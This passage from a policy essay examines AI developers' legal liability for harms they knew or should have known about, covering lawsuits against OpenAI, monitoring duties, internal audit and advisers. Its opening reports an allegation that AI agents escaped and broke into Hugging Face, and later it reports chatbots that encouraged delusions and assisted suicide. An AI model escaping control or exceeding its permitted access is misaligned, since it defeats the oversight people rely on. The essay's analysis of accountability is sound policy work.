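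The agents that broke into Hugging Face raise a similar question about knowledge inside a company. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November with three other advocacy groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI discovered the agents' escape only days afterwards. The groups want court orders rather than damages. If only the leaders' actual knowledge counted, OpenAI could say that those who handled the July failure did not understand the earlier warnings. But the company would be partly at fault for not passing those warnings on if the test is what it should have known.

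State attorneys general use a developer's knowledge differently, to argue that its public claims of safety were false. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits filed on 14 October by Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, although the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They point to whistleblowers as evidence that the company should have known. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

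OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Similar claims are now before courts in nine states, including Florida, which sued in June. These states don't have to prove that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police about anyone. But the theory gives developers a reason to promise less about safety, because a company that promised nothing would face little liability under it.

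### When only outsiders knew

A developer can hardly be blamed for ignoring a danger that only a victim could see. Its position changes once the victim reports it.

Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that an anonymous woman alleges her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Her lawyer says OpenAI refused to act for months. OpenAI says it suspended the account when it was first told, a day before she sued. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs.

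The dispute is partly about when a warning reached OpenAI, which a dated receipt could settle. Receipts would also protect developers from false claims that someone had warned them. But a company that makes its reporting channels hard to find shouldn't benefit from the lack of a receipt.

Sometimes the outsider who knows about a risk is also the one who should act on it. A dating site that ignores 200 complaints about one swindler is more clearly at fault than a model developer that saw only ordinary requests for letters. The school near Baltimore could likewise have easily had a person check its weapons detector's alarms. But a small product company may be unable to pay the damages for a large harm, which weakens its incentive to prevent one. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer would have its own reason to ask about complaints.

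Users can also be the ones who can most easily prevent a harm. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for court cases can check in minutes whether they exist, but a distressed 16-year-old can't be expected to protect himself from a chatbot in the same way. A user who commits a crime remains responsible for it, but the company may also have failed to take reasonable care.

Regulators become answerable when they have both the evidence and the power to act, but victims rarely get money from them. American law, for example, bars most suits over federal agencies' discretionary decisions, so officials answer mainly to elected politicians and voters. Governments may also be at fault for leaving a decision to companies. CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that Canada has no clear rule on what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour. After the Tumbler Ridge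 shooting, Owen and Hayes urged the government in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) to bring chatbots under a planned online harms law.

### The incentive not to look

If a company is liable only for dangers it knew about, each record it keeps of a danger could become evidence against it. A developer with no investigators would not have debated the Tumbler Ridge account internally, so lawyers would have had no record of such a debate to find.

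Early internet law had the same problem. In 1991, a federal court in New York held that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory statements in a forum whose contents it did not review. In 1995, a New York state court held that Prodigy, which did screen its message boards, could be liable as a publisher. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by not reviewing what users posted. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which among other things protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

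An invented example shows how the rules change a developer's choice. A chatbot contributes to ten serious harms a year, each costing its victims $5 million. A review programme would cost $4 million, spot eight of the dangers and prevent six of the harms, saving victims $30 million. The table shows what the developer would pay each year.

| Rule | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
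| It pays only for harms it knew about | $0 | $14 million |
| It also pays for harms that the programme would have spotted | $40 million | $14 million |
| It pays for every harm | $50 million | $24 million |
| It pays only for harms it knew about, unless it reported them | $0 | $4 million |
| It pays only for harms it knew about, plus a $20 million fine for having no programme | $20 million | $14 million |

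Under the first rule, the developer saves $14 million by not looking for risks. Protecting developers that report a danger reduces the penalty for looking, but they still have to pay for the programme, so not looking remains cheaper. In reality, companies also look because they want better products and fear bad publicity. A court also wouldn't make them pay for every harm they foresaw if they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

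### Three remedies

A duty to monitor deals with the problem directly. An official can check whether a company has a review programme before anyone dies, and the EU's code already requires its signatories to monitor models after release. But a company can satisfy the rule with a poor programme, and more monitoring means that software, and sometimes staff, read more private conversations. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they know about it, but not to search for it.

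Liability for what a firm should have known adapts more easily, because the standard can rise as methods improve. Once several developers test with long conversations, for instance, a rival would find it hard to justify testing only single questions. But courts act after the harm, often years later, and hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Judges would also have to decide what counts as a reasonable review of a billion conversations. The EU's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and discourages secrecy by letting a court presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose evidence when ordered to.

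The third remedy is to protect people and companies that report problems in good faith. American aviation has done this since 1976. Pilots can send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could stop lawyers from using a promptly filed report as proof of fault, while still letting victims sue over what the company did. If the rule also protected the company's conduct, a developer could report a danger, leave the model unchanged and avoid liability for the harm that followed.

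These remedies work best together. A duty to monitor, or liability for what a firm should have known, gives a developer a reason to look for risks, and narrow protection makes it less afraid to record and share what it finds.

### Who answers inside the company

Even a company that investigates a danger needs someone to check how it made its decisions. Many large firms have an internal audit team that checks other teams' work and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels at which such a team could work in an AI company. The last column of the table applies them to a case like Tumbler Ridge.

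| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly the results go out of date | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests of dangerous capabilities; whether refusals and classifiers work | Quickly | Does the model help a user plan an attack in a long conversation? |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response | Moderately | Can a banned user open a second account? |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, escalation and power to override | Slowly | Who can overrule an investigator who wants to call the police? |

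Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most and can delay releases. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer. They could also settle a dispute like the one about Lehane, if the auditors had a record of who made each decision. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, with a chief audit executive inside the company and outside specialists who see only the information they need. Auditors on the company's staff pose less of a security risk than outsiders but may be less independent.

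The proposal is a design, not a study of audits that AI companies have carried out. Internal auditors would also be tempted to write less, knowing that a plaintiff's lawyers might read their reports. Reporting to the board partly counters this temptation, because directors who have received a clear warning can't easily say they were unaware of the risk.

Directors also cannot always protect themselves by not asking about risks. In 2019, Delaware's supreme court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, over a deadly listeria outbreak. The suit alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. OpenAI is also a Delaware corporation, so its directors could face a similar claim if they had no way of learning about serious dangers. But shareholders bring such suits on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company rather than to victims.

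### Do advisers share responsibility?

O'Leary's letter says that mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases. Suppose OpenAI shows a psychologist ten of a user's 300 violent messages, and she concludes that an attack isn't imminent. She is answerable for reading those ten carefully, and perhaps for not asking for the rest. OpenAI is answerable for choosing the ten and for deciding whether to call the police. If she recommends calling the police and the company ignores her, she has done most of what an adviser can do, although an immediate threat to life might require her to call them herself.

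An adviser who publicly endorses a product takes on more responsibility. In 1969, a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval had appeared in advertisements for the shoes. The publisher could be liable if it had endorsed them without taking reasonable care. An AI evaluator that publicly agrees a model's risk is low is similarly responsible for the quality of that judgment and for telling readers what it could not check. It isn't responsible for the developer's decision to release the model unless it had the power to stop the release.

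Members of the public who help rank risks are less answerable, because they usually see only the information a company gives them and the company can reject their advice. If 1,000 people in a survey prefer a less restrictive chatbot, they have told the company what they want, but they can't accept the danger on behalf of someone else's child.

Consultation can still make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980: when many people contribute to a decision, each can blame the others. A company can reduce the problem by recording what it asked its advisers, what evidence it showed them, what they recommended and which employee made the decision. Without such a record, OpenAI could say after another shooting that experts had helped set its threshold, and the experts could say they had only given advice. The victims'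 families might never learn who decided not to call the police.
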